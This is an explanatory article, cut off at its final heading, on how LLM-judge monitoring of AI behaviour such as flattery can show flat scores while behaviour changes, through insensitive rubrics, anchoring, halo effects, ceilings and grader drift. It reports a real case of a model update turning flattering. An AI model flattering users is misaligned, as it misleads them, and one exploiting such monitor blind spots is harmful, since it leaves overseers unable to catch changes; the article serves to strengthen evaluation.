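# How to tell stable AI behaviour from an insensitive evaluation

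## Why a flat score does not by itself show stable behaviour

AI developers and outside evaluators measure how AI systems behave repeatedly, because any new version or quiet update may change how a system treats its users. Other AI systems now do much of this measuring. An *automated grader*, also called an LLM judge, is a language model that reads another model's output and gives it a score or a verdict. It follows a *rubric*, a set of written criteria and score descriptions supplied by its operator. A rubric for flattery might reserve a score of 1 for answers that contain none and describe what earns each higher score. The operator then plots the average score for each month or version.

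A flat score can mean that the system behaved the same way throughout, or that the evaluation would have produced a flat score whatever the system did. The two cases can look the same from outside. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o conspicuously flattering, although the pre-release evaluations had looked good.

### From behaviour to a point on the chart

One point on such a chart might be an average flattery score of 2.5 for April. The score is meant to reflect the system's behaviour in use, across a very large number of conversations in which the system praises a business plan or a poem as much as it deserves, or more. Nobody can score all of those, so the evaluator writes or samples a few hundred test situations meant to represent them, and the system answers each one. The grader is given each answer with the rubric and a prompt, and produces a score.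 A script then averages the scores.

In metrology, the science of measurement, a *measuring chain* is the series of elements that forms a single path for the signal from the sensor to the output, as defined in the international vocabulary of the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM, 2012). One of its examples runs from a microphone through an attenuator, a filter and an amplifier to a voltmeter. If the microphone is in the wrong room, even a perfect voltmeter can give a steady reading while the sound it is meant to measure changes. In an AI evaluation, the test situations correspond to the microphone, and the grader, its rubric and its prompt make up most of the rest of the chain. A change in behaviour affects the final score only if every link passes it on, and the score does not show where a change was lost.

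### The grader as a function

A short formula, which Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, use to describe what happens when a newer version replaces a grader, covers the middle of the chain:

score = g(w·z + b)

Here z is a list of the qualities of an answer that affect its score, such as how flattering, accurate and clear it is. The list w gives each quality a weight, and w·z is the sum of the qualities multiplied by their weights. The offset b is the grader's severity or leniency, which lowers or raises the total for every answer by the same amount. The function g converts the total into a score on the rubric's scale. A higher total always gives a higher score, but g may be steep or almost flat.

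A new offset raises or lowers all the scores without changing the order of the answers. New weights change the order of some answers, for example because accuracy now counts for more than clarity. A flatter g brings the scores closer together, until answers of quite different quality score nearly the same.

As a running example, let z be a single quality, flattery, measured from 0 (none) to 10 (unrelenting). Over some months, the system's true flattery rises from 3 to 5. Two graders score the same answers from 1 to 6, where a higher score means more flattery.

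| | Response | Score at z = 3 | Score at z = 5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A | 4 + 0.1z | 4.3 | 4.5 | 0.2 |
| Grader B | 1 + 0.5z | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1.0 |

With one quality and a straight-line response, the weight and the slope of g combine into a single number, 0.1 for grader A and 0.5 for grader B, and the constants 4 and 1 serve as the offset. The system behaved the same way in both cases, but on a chart whose axis runs from 1 to 6, grader A's line looks level while grader B's climbs by a fifth of the scale.

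### Sensitivity, resolution, reliability and validity

*Sensitivity* is how much the score changes when the behaviour changes by a known amount. JCGM defines it as the change in an instrument's indication divided by the change in the thing measured, so grader A has a sensitivity of 0.1 and grader B has a sensitivity of 0.5. JCGM adds that sensitivity can depend on the value of the thing measured. For example, a grader that separates mild flattery from none may be unable to separate heavy flattery from very heavy flattery because both already get the top score, which is called a *ceiling effect*.

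*Resolution* is a grader's ability to give different scores to answers that differ, and a grader loses it when most answers get the same score. Rounding alone can reduce resolution. If grader A can give only whole numbers, every answer with flattery below 5 gets a 4 and every answer with flattery of 5 or more gets a 5. An answer's flattery could go from 0 to 4.9 and back without changing its score. JCGM calls such an interval a *dead band*. For grader B, under the same rule, the dead band is only 2 points wide.

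*Reliability* means that the same material, scored again under the same conditions, gets the same score. It is the easiest of these properties to test, because testing it requires no knowledge of the true behaviour, but it is also the easiest to over-interpret. A grader that gives every answer a 4 is perfectly reliable, yet its scores contain no information about the answers. Averaging several runs of a grader does not solve this problem. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay grading on public essay collections, found that averaging repeated calls made scores more stable but no more accurate, and it describes this as replication sharpening "a biased number".

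Real graders do change their verdicts, but some do so surprisingly rarely. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, measured consistency and sensitivity separately by making two kinds of small edit to scientific claims. The graders were supposed to assess whether each claim went beyond its evidence. Some edits, such as a change of format or word order, did not affect this. Others made the claim broader or firmer than the evidence allowed, and human annotators confirmed which edits did so. Across seven graders, verdicts stayed the same in 94.5% of cases where they should have, but changed in only 31.9% of cases where they should have. These graders would have passed an audit that checked only consistency.

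"Reliability" can mean either repeatability or internal consistency (how well a scale's items agree with one another). A grader that always gives a 4 is repeatable even though it registers no differences. A scale that registers no differences cannot do well on coefficients of internal consistency, because these compare real differences between patients with noise. In health research, *Responsiveness*, a study of three patient scales, found that internal consistency went together almost perfectly with the ability to pick up change in patients, with rank correlations from 0.90 to 1.00. This is only a limited objection to separating reliability from sensitivity, because the finding concerns internal consistency rather than repeatability.

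The coefficients can also mislead when evaluators apply them to automated graders, because they depend on how widely the graded answers differ in quality. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) computed a coefficient of 0.5223 for a grader's verdicts on 180 short answers, while error-free verdicts gave 0.5231. In simulation, with the rate of grader error fixed, the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on the spread in answer quality. The same grader may therefore get a high coefficient on a varied set of answers and a low one on a uniform set.

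*Validity* concerns whether scores support the conclusions drawn from them. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) follows the argument-based tradition in treating validity as a property of the interpretation, not the instrument, so a grader can be valid for one purpose and not for another. For tracking change, *How discriminating are discriminative instruments?*, a work on quality-of-life questionnaires, lists two requirements, reliability and sensitivity to change. *The COSMIN checklist for evaluating the methodological quality of studies* calls the second "responsiveness" and defines it as the validity of a change score, whereas ordinary validity applies to a single score. Ranking two very different models correctly is some evidence that a grader's single scores are valid, but it does not establish that a measured change of zero over a month means the behaviour stayed the same.

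### Five premises

The inference "scores are flat, so behaviour is stable" needs all of the following to be true:

1. The test situations bring out the behaviour.
2. The score responds to the behaviour over the range in which it may move.
3. The grader has not changed.
4. There are enough data to show a change of the size that matters.
5. Opposite changes in subgroups do not cancel.

A score can stay flat because the test leaves out the situations in which the behaviour occurs. Suppose the system flatters people mainly when they share their own work late in a long, friendly conversation, but the test set consists of single factual questions. Flattery in the test stays near 0, and grader B returns about 1.0 every month. The line is level and low, which looks reassuring. Inspecting the grader won't reveal the problem, because it correctly scores the responses it receives.

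**Response.** The second premise fails for Grader A, whose line rises only from 4.3 to 4.5 while the behaviour moves by a fifth of its whole range. With a ceiling effect, the line instead runs along the top of the scale. Something similar is common in AI benchmarks, the standard test sets on which developers compare models. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reports an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks that found high or very high saturation in 29, meaning that the leading models' scores had bunched together. It notes that scores can bunch below the nominal top of the scale. A line in the middle of the chart therefore doesn't prove that the score had room to move. Grader A, for example, cannot give anything less than 4 or more than 5.

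A score can stay flat while behaviour changes if a change in the grader cancels out the change in behaviour. Suppose grader B's offset falls from 1 to 0 while flattery rises from 3 to 5. The old score was 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5, and the new one is 0 + 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. Exact cancellation would be a fluke, but partial cancellation is enough to hide much of a change. *LLM Judges as Raters* recorded a shift of up to 13% of the scale when a newer version from the same model family took over the grading. On the 1-to-6 scale, that is up to 0.65 points. A downward shift of that size would hide about two thirds of the one-point rise that grader B would otherwise have shown.

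**Enough data.** With too little data, the line usually wobbles, and the reader dismisses the wobble as noise. Suppose individual scores have a standard deviation of 1 point under either grader, and each month's average rests on 100 answers. The *minimum detectable effect*, the smallest true difference that a comparison of two months would detect with 80% probability, is then about 0.4 points at the usual 5% significance level. That corresponds to a change in flattery of 0.8 for grader B and 4 for grader A, which is twice the rise that really happened. Grader A would need about 400 answers a month to detect that rise with the same probability. More data can therefore make up for low sensitivity, provided the slope is not zero. Few published comparisons give readers enough information to do this calculation. Of 445 benchmark articles in a review that Ulurmak and Kurban cite, 16% used uncertainty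 estimates or statistical tests.

Stability is harder to show for rare behaviour, because the flat score is a row of zeros. In *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a protocol for testing evaluators, 0 false alarms in 20 trials still left an upper limit of 13.9% on the true rate, at 95% confidence. By the same arithmetic, pushing the limit below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a single event. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves that for any fixed budget of independent trials, there is a rate of harm below which a result of zero harms is uninformative, however varied the prompts. The remedy it identifies is a stricter grader that also flags borderline answers. This counts a more frequent event, whose rate may be high enough to detect within the budget.

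**No cancellation.** An average can stay flat because opposite changes cancel out. Suppose flattery towards beginners rises from 3 to 5 while flattery towards experts falls from 3 to 1, with equal numbers of each in the test set. Grader B gives the beginners' answers 3.5 and the experts' answers 1.5, so the average stays at 2.5. The averaging hides the change even though the grader is sensitive and constant and the situations are well chosen, and a larger sample would not help. The same can happen within a single answer if one overall score rewards accuracy and penalises flattery with equal weight, and both rise by the same amount. Chen and colleagues found a version of this when they studied the effect of demanding accuracy. The breadth of claims and the firmness of their wording changed in opposite directions, which a pooled measure of overclaiming concealed.

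Separate evidence for each premise may not support the conclusion. Reynolds (2026) writes in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that "warranted links don't automatically make a warranted chain". A team might show that last year's grader was sensitive to flattery between 0 and 3, and that this year's grader has been constant since January. Both findings can be sound and still leave open whether this year's grader responds to flattery between 3 and 5.

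### Assay sensitivity

Drug trials can have the same problem. A company often compares a new drug with an established one to show that the new drug is no worse. If the trial finds no difference, both drugs may have worked, or neither may have had any effect in that trial, for instance because the patients did not take their pills or would have recovered anyway. The finding is therefore informative only if the trial could have detected a difference. *Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2000), guideline E10 of ICH, an international body that harmonises drug regulation, uses the term *assay sensitivity* for a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one.

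A trial that finds a difference between treatments demonstrates its own assay sensitivity, meaning its ability to detect such a difference, but a trial that finds none needs other evidence of it. The American edition, FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), accepts a record of similar trials regularly telling effective drugs from ineffective ones, combined with good conduct of the present trial. Some effective drugs lack such a record. Well-run trials of antidepressants, among other treatments, often fail to separate the drug from a placebo, so showing that a new drug performs similarly to an established antidepressant proves little. A better solution is a three-arm trial with the new drug, the established drug and a placebo. If the established drug beats the placebo, the trial could detect an effect, so a poor result for the new drug is evidence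 against that drug.

The FDA guideline's remarks on side effects are its closest parallel to monitoring an AI system, where the hoped-for result is also that nothing bad appears. If a trial finds equal rates of a side effect with drug and placebo, that means little unless the trial would have detected the side effect had the drug caused it. The guideline says such a study should ordinarily include a treatment that does cause the side effect. It also notes that because sloppiness blurs differences, researchers who want to find no difference have less reason to run a careful trial than those who want to find one. The same is true of a developer who wants a flat score.

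A *positive control*, a known effect added on purpose, shows only whether an analysis can detect effects of that size. *SignalAudit-QD* (2026) tested whether outside signals such as patent data improve forecasts of AI-related queries and found practically no effect. It then added artificial signals of four different strengths to the data, and the analysis detected only the strongest, so the original null result could not rule out a small effect. *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back* (2026), a study in affective audio modelling, shows that an analysis can miss effects even when its positive controls pass. Its analysis of individual people was clearly negative, but a power calculation then showed that 30 trials per person were too few to reveal any plausible effect.

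## Experiments on how rubrics and prompts hold scores in place

A grader's instructions can make its scores less sensitive. *Anchoring* is the pull of the rubric, the prompt or an earlier score on a new score, regardless of what the answer deserves. In the formula score = g(w·z + b), an anchor can flatten g, reduce the weight on the quality of interest, or shift the offset b. A flatter g or a lower weight hides changes in behaviour every month. A shifted offset hides a change only if the instructions change partway through the record; otherwise it raises or lowers every month's scores equally.

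### How instructions fix a score in advance

If a flattery rubric describes a 3 as "somewhat flattering" and a 4 as "quite flattering", the grader has to decide where one ends and the other begins. This leaves room for influences unrelated to the answer, such as the number itself. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) kept every score description but reversed the numbering, so that 1 rather than 5 meant "excellent". They then converted the scores back, so that a 2 on the reversed five-point scale became 6 − 2 = 4.

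A grader that follows the descriptions should agree with itself as often across the two numberings as it does when it scores the same answers twice under one numbering. On a set of summaries, Gemma-4-31B agreed with itself 97.7% of the time under one numbering but only 80.8% across the two, a gap of 16.9 percentage points. The gap for gpt-5.4 was 4.2 points. The gap exceeded 2 points in 30 of the 35 combinations of seven graders and five benchmarks.

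The gap tended to be small when the grader could check a criterion against a source text, such as whether a summary's claims appear in the original. It was larger for coherence and relevance, where the grader has to set its own standard. This fits the idea that vague criteria leave more room for anchoring, which Kim and colleagues offer only as a hypothesis. However, gpt-5.4 had its largest gap on the checkable criterion.

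A default, which tells the grader what score to give when unsure, fixes scores more directly. Arena-Hard Auto is a benchmark of 500 difficult user queries on which a grader compares each model's answers with those of a baseline model. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) analyses this benchmark using a grader prompt that includes the instruction "When in doubt, choose A=B", where A=B means a tie. A monitoring rubric with a similar rule, such as "if unsure, give a 3", would keep doubtful cases at 3 until the behaviour changed enough to remove the doubt.

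The software around the grader can also record ties that the grader never gave. In this analysis, it recorded "no preference" whenever it could not find a verdict in the grader's output. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as grader, that happened in 0.12% of cases for correctness but in 33.1% for safety.

### Reversing the rubric

If a grader follows its rubric, reversing a criterion should reverse the verdict. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,000 medical conversations from HealthBench, which come with criteria written by clinicians. The answers came from two small models, Gemma and LLaMA. Mistral-7B rewrote the criteria to ask for the opposite, while the conversations and answers stayed the same. The researchers inspected the rewritten criteria by hand. The grader, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, reversed its verdict in only 16.8% of pairs for Gemma's answers and 32.2%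 for LLaMA's.

Nearly all the unchanged verdicts were "violated" both times, which happened in 82.4% of all pairs for Gemma and 64.7% for LLaMA. Some of these verdicts may have been correct. If the original criterion requires the right dose of a drug and the reversed one requires a wrong dose, an answer that mentions no dose violates both. The flip rates may therefore understate how well the graders followed the text of the criteria.

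A companion experiment avoids this problem by keeping the criterion fixed and changing the answer. Mistral-7B wrote one answer to satisfy each criterion and another to violate it, which gave 493 usable pairs. The grader passed only the satisfying answer in 37.7% of pairs and only the violating answer in 17.8%. By the paper's counts, it passed 59% of all the answers written to satisfy the criterion and 40% of those written to violate it. If a system went from always violating a criterion to always satisfying it, this grader's pass rate would rise by about 20 points instead of 100. Mistral-7B may not always have written the answer it was asked for, which could explain some of the shortfall.

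These rates come from one small 2024 grader, so they are weak evidence of how often current graders fail. The same kinds of error still occur, however. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) describes a case in which a rubric required a programmer to merge similar software tests. GPT-5.4 passed the work because some tests met the requirement, although others violated it. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 failed an answer for omitting a statement that the rubric did not require. Both cases are selected examples, so they don't show how common such errors are.

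Bagaria and colleagues also trained a classifier on the criteria without the answers. It predicted the grader's HealthBench verdicts with a balanced accuracy of 80% to 88%, where guessing would give 50%. They warn that the wording of a criterion may partly determine the verdict. But some criteria are harder to meet, and a classifier can learn which ones small models usually fail. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) varied the rubric while holding the grader fixed and found that the rubric was the larger factor. It interprets the prediction result as consistent with rubrics working as intended. The prediction result fits both interpretations, so the reversal experiments matter more.

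The reversal result is a serious problem for a grader that has to follow a changing criterion. Suppose a team revises its rubric so that praising a plan without mentioning its main flaw now counts as flattery. If the score does not move, the team may conclude that the system already met the stricter standard. However, the grader may still be applying the old standard, or may tend to pass or fail answers regardless of the rubric. The team can check by selecting answers that should score differently under the old and new rubrics, then testing whether the grader scores them differently.

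### An earlier score in the prompt

Some pipelines leave earlier results in the prompt, for example when a system revises an answer until it passes. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, measured the effect on eight graders. They used 20 fixed answer texts of moderate to good quality and a scale from 0 to 5, with a pass mark of 4. Each grader scored each text many times under three conditions:

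1. The prompt contained only the task, the answer and the rubric.
2. The prompt also said that the answer was a revision.
3. The prompt said that the answer was a revision and gave an attempt number and an earlier score, drawn at random from 0 up to 3.99.

The averages were lower with the earlier score than with the plain prompt, even though the text stayed the same and the earlier score was random. A grader that judged only the text would have given the same average with both prompts. The shift ranged from −0.009 (indistinguishable from zero) for Llama-3.1-8B to −0.706 for Claude-4.5-Sonnet, whose pass rate fell by 22 percentage points. GPT-4.1 shifted by −0.411.

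The experiment does not isolate the effect of the earlier score, because the prompt that included it also contained an attempt number and had a different layout. Kapetanovic and colleagues note that separating these effects would require a matching prompt with an irrelevant number. Every earlier score was also failing, so the graders may have been drawn towards a low number or become stricter with work that had already failed.

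If a model is pulled towards an earlier score, its new score should be lower when the earlier score is 1.0 than when it is 3.9. On one creative-writing text, GPT-4.1's average score fell from 5.00 with the plain prompt to 4.36 when the prompt included an earlier score, but the size of the earlier score made almost no difference. On one summarisation text, by contrast, each additional point in the earlier score raised GPT-4.1's new score by about 0.27.

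In a monthly record, added strictness that is the same every month lowers the line without changing its slope, while a pull towards last month's score delays any change. Suppose grader B from the running example gave last month's score a weight of 27% and this month's answers 73%. The true rise from 2.5 to 3.5 would appear as 3.23 in the first month and 3.43 in the second. If the prompt contained the same old score of 2.5 every month, the line would stay at 3.23 and never show the rest of the rise.

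Showing a model an earlier label can also preserve errors. In a second experiment, GPT-4.1 re-examined 222 marketing messages that an older classifier had labelled incorrectly under a compliance policy. It repeated the old label in 65.8% of cases without seeing it, and in 81.5% when the prompt included the label and the other revision details. The share of errors it corrected fell from 21.6% to 11.3%.

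### Criteria that blur into one impression

Human raters often let their general impression of a piece of work influence their score on every criterion, which psychologists call the *halo effect*. Graders show a similar pattern. On Arena-Hard Auto, Feuer and colleagues had four graders compare answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style before giving an overall verdict. The rank correlations between most pairs of criteria, averaged over the graders, were above 0.93, so the five scores carried little more information than one.

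A change in one criterion is then hard to see because it spreads across all the scores. Suppose each of the five scores is 90% general impression and 10% the quality it is named after, and the impression is the average of all five qualities. If one quality rises by 1 point, the impression rises by 0.2. The score for that quality rises by 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.28, and each of the other four rises by 0.18, which looks like a slight improvement in everything. If the impression depends mostly on something else, such as fluency, even this small movement may disappear.

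The overall verdict can also hide a change. Feuer and colleagues tried to predict it from the five criterion scores, using a weighted sum and then a more flexible formula with squares and products. The better formula still left 26% of the variance in verdicts unexplained for GPT-4o-mini and up to 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B without reasoning. With a grader like DeepSeek-R1-32B, the overall verdict might not reflect a change even when a criterion score does.

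Neither finding measures only grader error, because good models tend to be better at everything and some correlation between criteria is therefore real. *LLM Judges as Raters*, the essay-grading audit, statistically removed the effect of the essays' overall quality. The correlations between criteria then fell from 0.48 to 0.79 across 12 graders to an average of 0.264, close to the 0.26 of its most halo-prone human raters. *LLM Judges as Raters* also warns that such figures depend heavily on the calibration: correlations for the same human raters were 0.00 to 0.26 under one calibration and 0.36 to 0.59 under another. The evidence that some halo exists is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular amount.

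Some of the unexplained verdicts may also come from graders following their instructions. Under the Arena-Hard Auto prompt, graders had to decide how much each criterion mattered for the task. A formula with one fixed set of weights cannot reproduce weights that vary by task, so a grader that followed this instruction would also leave some variance unexplained. The prompt also included a statement that short answers typically score higher on both correctness and conciseness, which encouraged graders to blur the two criteria.

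### Why irrelevant wording can move a score that relevant changes do not

Graders that miss a reversed criterion still react to small changes in phrasing. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) gave 25 graders pairs of instructions that were meant to ask the same thing, such as whether a statement is "factually correct" and whether it is "accurate". They compared each grader's agreement across the two wordings with its agreement when it received the same wording twice. Rewording reduced agreement by 18.1 percentage points for coherence ratings from 1 to 5, and by 3.4 to 5.7 points on three tasks with only two possible answers.

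Most of the changed coherence ratings moved by one point. When Bellibatlu and colleagues merged the five levels into two, the loss fell to 7.4 points. Nobody independently confirmed that the paired instructions are exactly equivalent, so differences in meaning may explain part of the effect.

The paradox comes from treating sensitivity as one general property. A grader can respond strongly to one part of its prompt and weakly to another. Qwen2.5-7B, which often kept its verdict when the criterion was reversed, lowered its scores by 0.233 in the prior-score experiment when the prompt described an earlier failed attempt.

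Grader A from the running example scores an answer with flattery z as 4 + 0.1z, rounded to a whole number. An answer with flattery of 4 has an unrounded score of 4.4 and gets a 4. If a new wording raises the offset from 4 to 4.15, the unrounded score becomes 4.55 and the answer gets a 5. Under the old wording, flattery could fall from 4 to 0, within the dead band, and the answer would still get a 4. When a grader responds weakly to flattery, many answers have unrounded scores close to the same boundary, so small shifts in the offset have a relatively large effect.

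Routine monitoring does not reveal this sensitivity to wording, because the operator uses the same prompt every month. The wording affects every month's scores in the same way, so it adds no variation between months. The scores can be steady even though a different prompt would have put them at another level. A change in scores after rewording also does not show that the grader would react to a change in behaviour.

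### Rubric redesign and its limits

Removing anchors from the prompt is the simplest remedy, and it is more dependable than telling the grader to ignore them. On one summarisation text, Kapetanovic and colleagues found that GPT-4.1's shift grew from −0.43 to −0.46 with an explicit warning to disregard earlier scores, and to −0.63 with an instruction to analyse each criterion step by step. On the compliance labels, however, the same warning removed the average loss of accuracy. To reduce the effect of the numbering, Kim and colleagues suggest scoring each answer under both numberings and averaging the results. This improved correlation with human ratings in 13 of 14 combinations, but by no more than 0.04, and it doubles the cost of grading.

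*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested RULERS, a system that addresses vagueness by making rubrics more concrete. It converts a rubric into a checklist with a description for each score and uses it unchanged for every answer. The grader marks each item as absent, partly present or clearly present and cites evidence from the answer, and the system checks that evidence against the text where it can. The system then uses 200 human-scored examples to convert the results to the human scale.

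The table shows how well GPT-4o-mini's scores agreed with human scores, measured by quadratic weighted kappa. A kappa of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Method | Student essays | Summaries | Language learners' essays | Text written from data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| One overall score, calibrated to human scores | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
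| Separate calls for each trait | 0.56 | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| Full RULERS | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| RULERS without the fixed checklist | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| RULERS without required evidence | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.56 |

The full system did best on all four datasets, and calibration alone does not explain its lead. Removing the fixed checklist lowered performance by only 0.02 to 0.07, and removing the required evidence lowered it by only 0.02 to 0.05. Some of these differences are smaller than their standard errors, but all are in the same direction.

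Hong and colleagues acknowledge that a checklist made from a vague rubric may remain vague. Quotations are also of limited use when the fault is an omission. If a system flatters someone by not mentioning the main flaw in their plan, the grader has no passage to quote as evidence. RULERS calibrates its scores to human scores only once. If an operator recalibrated every month to the same distribution of human scores, the monthly averages would stay level however the system's behaviour changed.

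These experiments all measured agreement with human scores on a fixed set of answers. They make it plausible that scores from a redesigned rubric would also reflect a change in behaviour better, but none of them tested this.

Judging one criterion per call is meant to stop the grader from carrying an impression from one criterion to the next within the same reply. Results are mixed. In the table, separate calls beat a single overall score on three datasets but did far worse on summaries. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested three low-cost graders from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek with and without separate calls. It used separate calls as the primary mode, following earlier work that recommends them to avoid this halo effect, but its main conclusions were the same either way. On criteria with graded levels, the graders still agreed more with one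 another than with the human labels, so separate calls did not remove their shared errors.

When Feuer and colleagues had graders judge each criterion in a separate call, the ranking of the models stayed largely the same, but the scores changed dramatically. An operator who switches to this method mid-year therefore cannot treat the later scores as a continuation of the earlier ones.

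## What the scores already collected can show

An operator whose monthly averages have stayed flat can learn from the individual scores behind them before running any new test. Those scores show how much of the scale the grader uses, and their spread determines how small a change the averages could have revealed.

### The shape of the scores

Four figures describe how crowded a set of scores is: the share of answers with the most common score, the share with the maximum score, the standard deviation, and the share of pairs of answers that tie. The last is found by squaring the share of answers at each score and adding up the squares. If 70% of answers get a 4, 20% get a 5 and 10% get a 3, the share of tied pairs is 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54, or 54%. The scores can't show which answer in a tied pair is more flattering.

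Fahimi, Pottanigari and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving What Matters*, got very similar scores for different models when choosing one to summarise documents. A grader scored summaries by five models from 1 to 10, and the models' averages ranged from 9.01 to 9.42 on scientific papers, from 9.00 to 9.34 on government reports and from 9.23 to 9.55 on patents. On a separate score for avoiding invented content, every average was at least 9.972. On 445 contracts, which the grader scored from 0 to 1, eight models' averages for avoiding invented content differed by at most 0.00225. Fahimi and colleagues concluded that the scores could no longer be used to rank the models effectively.

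The narrow ranges alone do not prove this. With 6,440 documents in the set of scientific papers, a gap of 0.05 between two models' averages would usually be enough to rule out chance if individual scores had a standard deviation of 1 point. The actual gaps went up to 0.41. The case is stronger for the invented-content score, where an average of 9.972 leaves only 0.028 points for improvement. But a model that began to invent more could still score lower, provided the grader noticed.

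The same grading method did produce low scores in another test, where the models had to summarise several related documents in 100 words. The overall averages fell from 9.1–9.4 to 4.2–6.8, and the invented-content score fell by about 5 points. Fahimi and colleagues attribute the fall to the grader treating omitted details as fabricated ones. The scores can therefore change a lot, but here they apparently fell because of omissions rather than invented content.

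To replace the crowded scores, Fahimi and colleagues extracted the main facts, questions and details from each document and checked which of them a summary preserved. On the contracts, the gap between the highest and lowest model averages was 0.32 to 0.48 on the new measures, and at most 0.182 on the old criteria. They had no human preferences to confirm that the new measures ranked the models correctly. A measure that gave higher scores for something irrelevant, such as a summary's length, could spread the models just as widely.

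### Scores that rise too slowly

Scores can also bunch together away from the ends of the scale. If human scores exist for some answers, the operator can calculate how much the grader's score rises for each additional point of human score. Rao and Callison-Burch did this for 258 essays by language learners, each rated by two people from 1 to 5 on six traits. The increase ranged from 0.29 points for one setting of Jev, a classifier-like model that returns probabilities instead of text, to 0.44 points for Gemini 3.8 Flash. When people scored one essay two points above another, these graders scored it only 0.6 to 0.9 points higher on average.

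One human rater's score rose by only 0.50 for each point of the other's. That slope is not directly comparable with Gemini's, which is almost as high, because noise in the score on the horizontal axis flattens a slope. The graders were measured against the average of two human ratings, which is less noisy than a single rating. If the two raters were equally noisy and made independent errors, a slope of 0.50 means that half the variance in a single rating is noise. Averaging two ratings halves the noise variance, so noise makes up only a third of the variance in the average. A third human rater measured against that average would have a slope of about 0.67, which is a fairer comparison for the graders' 0.29 to 0.44. Rao and Callison-Burch likewise warn that the comparison with 0.50 understates how much the graders compressed the scale.

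Correcting a grader's severity does not solve this problem. When Rao and Callison-Burch added one level to every essay score from another setting of Jev, exact agreement with the human scores rose from 13.4% to 50.4%. The slope stayed the same, apart from the effect of capping scores at 5, because adding a level changes the offset b in the formula but not the flatness of g.

A slope also needs to be read alongside the noise, because if compression shrinks a grader's noise as much as its slope, the grader can detect the same changes as before. The same setting of Jev ranked the essays about as well as a single human rater did (rank correlation 0.48 for both), although this comparison again favours the grader.

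### When most answers get full marks

*Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) describes a field experiment in which a ceiling affected the result. Employees of the retailer Gap received one of two kinds of training in using AI, then each wrote a response to concerns about the company's adoption of AI. GPT-4o-mini graded the 210 responses on four criteria, for a maximum of 20 points. It gave full marks to 68.1% of them, so at least 46% of all pairs of responses received the same score.

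The first group averaged 17.3 and the second 18.1, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.223). However, full marks made up 61.8% of scores in the first group and 77.0% in the second (p = 0.022). Farach and colleagues chose this comparison after seeing the ceiling effect, and the difference was no longer significant when they counted every score of 17 or more. Also, 55% of the second group submitted no response, compared with 37% of the first, and one group worked in the morning and the other in the afternoon. The effect of the training therefore remains in doubt. Still, an operator who looked only at the averages would have missed the difference in full marks.

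Agreement between graders did not reveal the ceiling. The scores of GPT-4o-mini and the larger GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.92 on 176 documents from the experiment's two tasks. Human raters, however, gave the responses they scored an average of 11.8, compared with the grader's 17.3, which suggests that the grader's leniency caused part of the crowding near the ceiling. The human scores are a rough guide, because the raters agreed only modestly with one another.

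### Crowded scores can be correct

A grader that gives nearly everything 5 out of 5 may be right, and one way to check is to give it weaker material. Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026), in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, had four graders score mostly human-written reference texts in 27 languages from 1 to 5. Average scores for question answering and human translations were above 4.5. The researchers then gave three of the graders translations and summaries produced by AI systems. The table shows the averages and standard deviations for these two tasks.

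| Grader | Average, reference texts | Average, AI outputs | Standard deviation, reference texts | Standard deviation, AI outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 32B | 4.35 | 3.68 | 0.68 | 1.41 |
| Qwen 32B | 4.42 | 3.35 | 0.61 | 1.03 |
| Qwen 72B | 4.31 | 3.32 | 0.72 | 1.18 |

All three averages fell and all three spreads grew, so the material caused at least part of the ceiling. Mehrabi and colleagues did not repeat the test for question answering, where crowding was also strong. A wider spread shows that the graders could give low scores, but not that they gave them to the right texts. On a separate set of 12,565 translations involving African languages, the graders' rank correlations with human scores were between 0.22 and 0.46.

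The opposite test is to keep the material the same and change the grader. Son, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, had four models grade solutions to research-level mathematics problems from 1 to 10. For each problem, five of the nine AI-written solutions were wrong. The two GPT-OSS models used most of the scale, but the two Qwen3 models' scores were heavily concentrated near 10. Since all four graded the same solutions, this ceiling came from the graders.

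Even so, the larger Qwen3 model separated correct from incorrect solutions about as well as the GPT-OSS models. Given one of each, it scored the correct solution higher 69.5% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 69.0% and 71.4% for the two GPT-OSS models. Son and colleagues ran each grader 64 times per solution, which probably helped, because an average of many 9s and 10s can fall between the two. Crowded scores therefore don't measure a grader's sensitivity, though they are a good reason to test it.

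### How small a change the averages could have revealed

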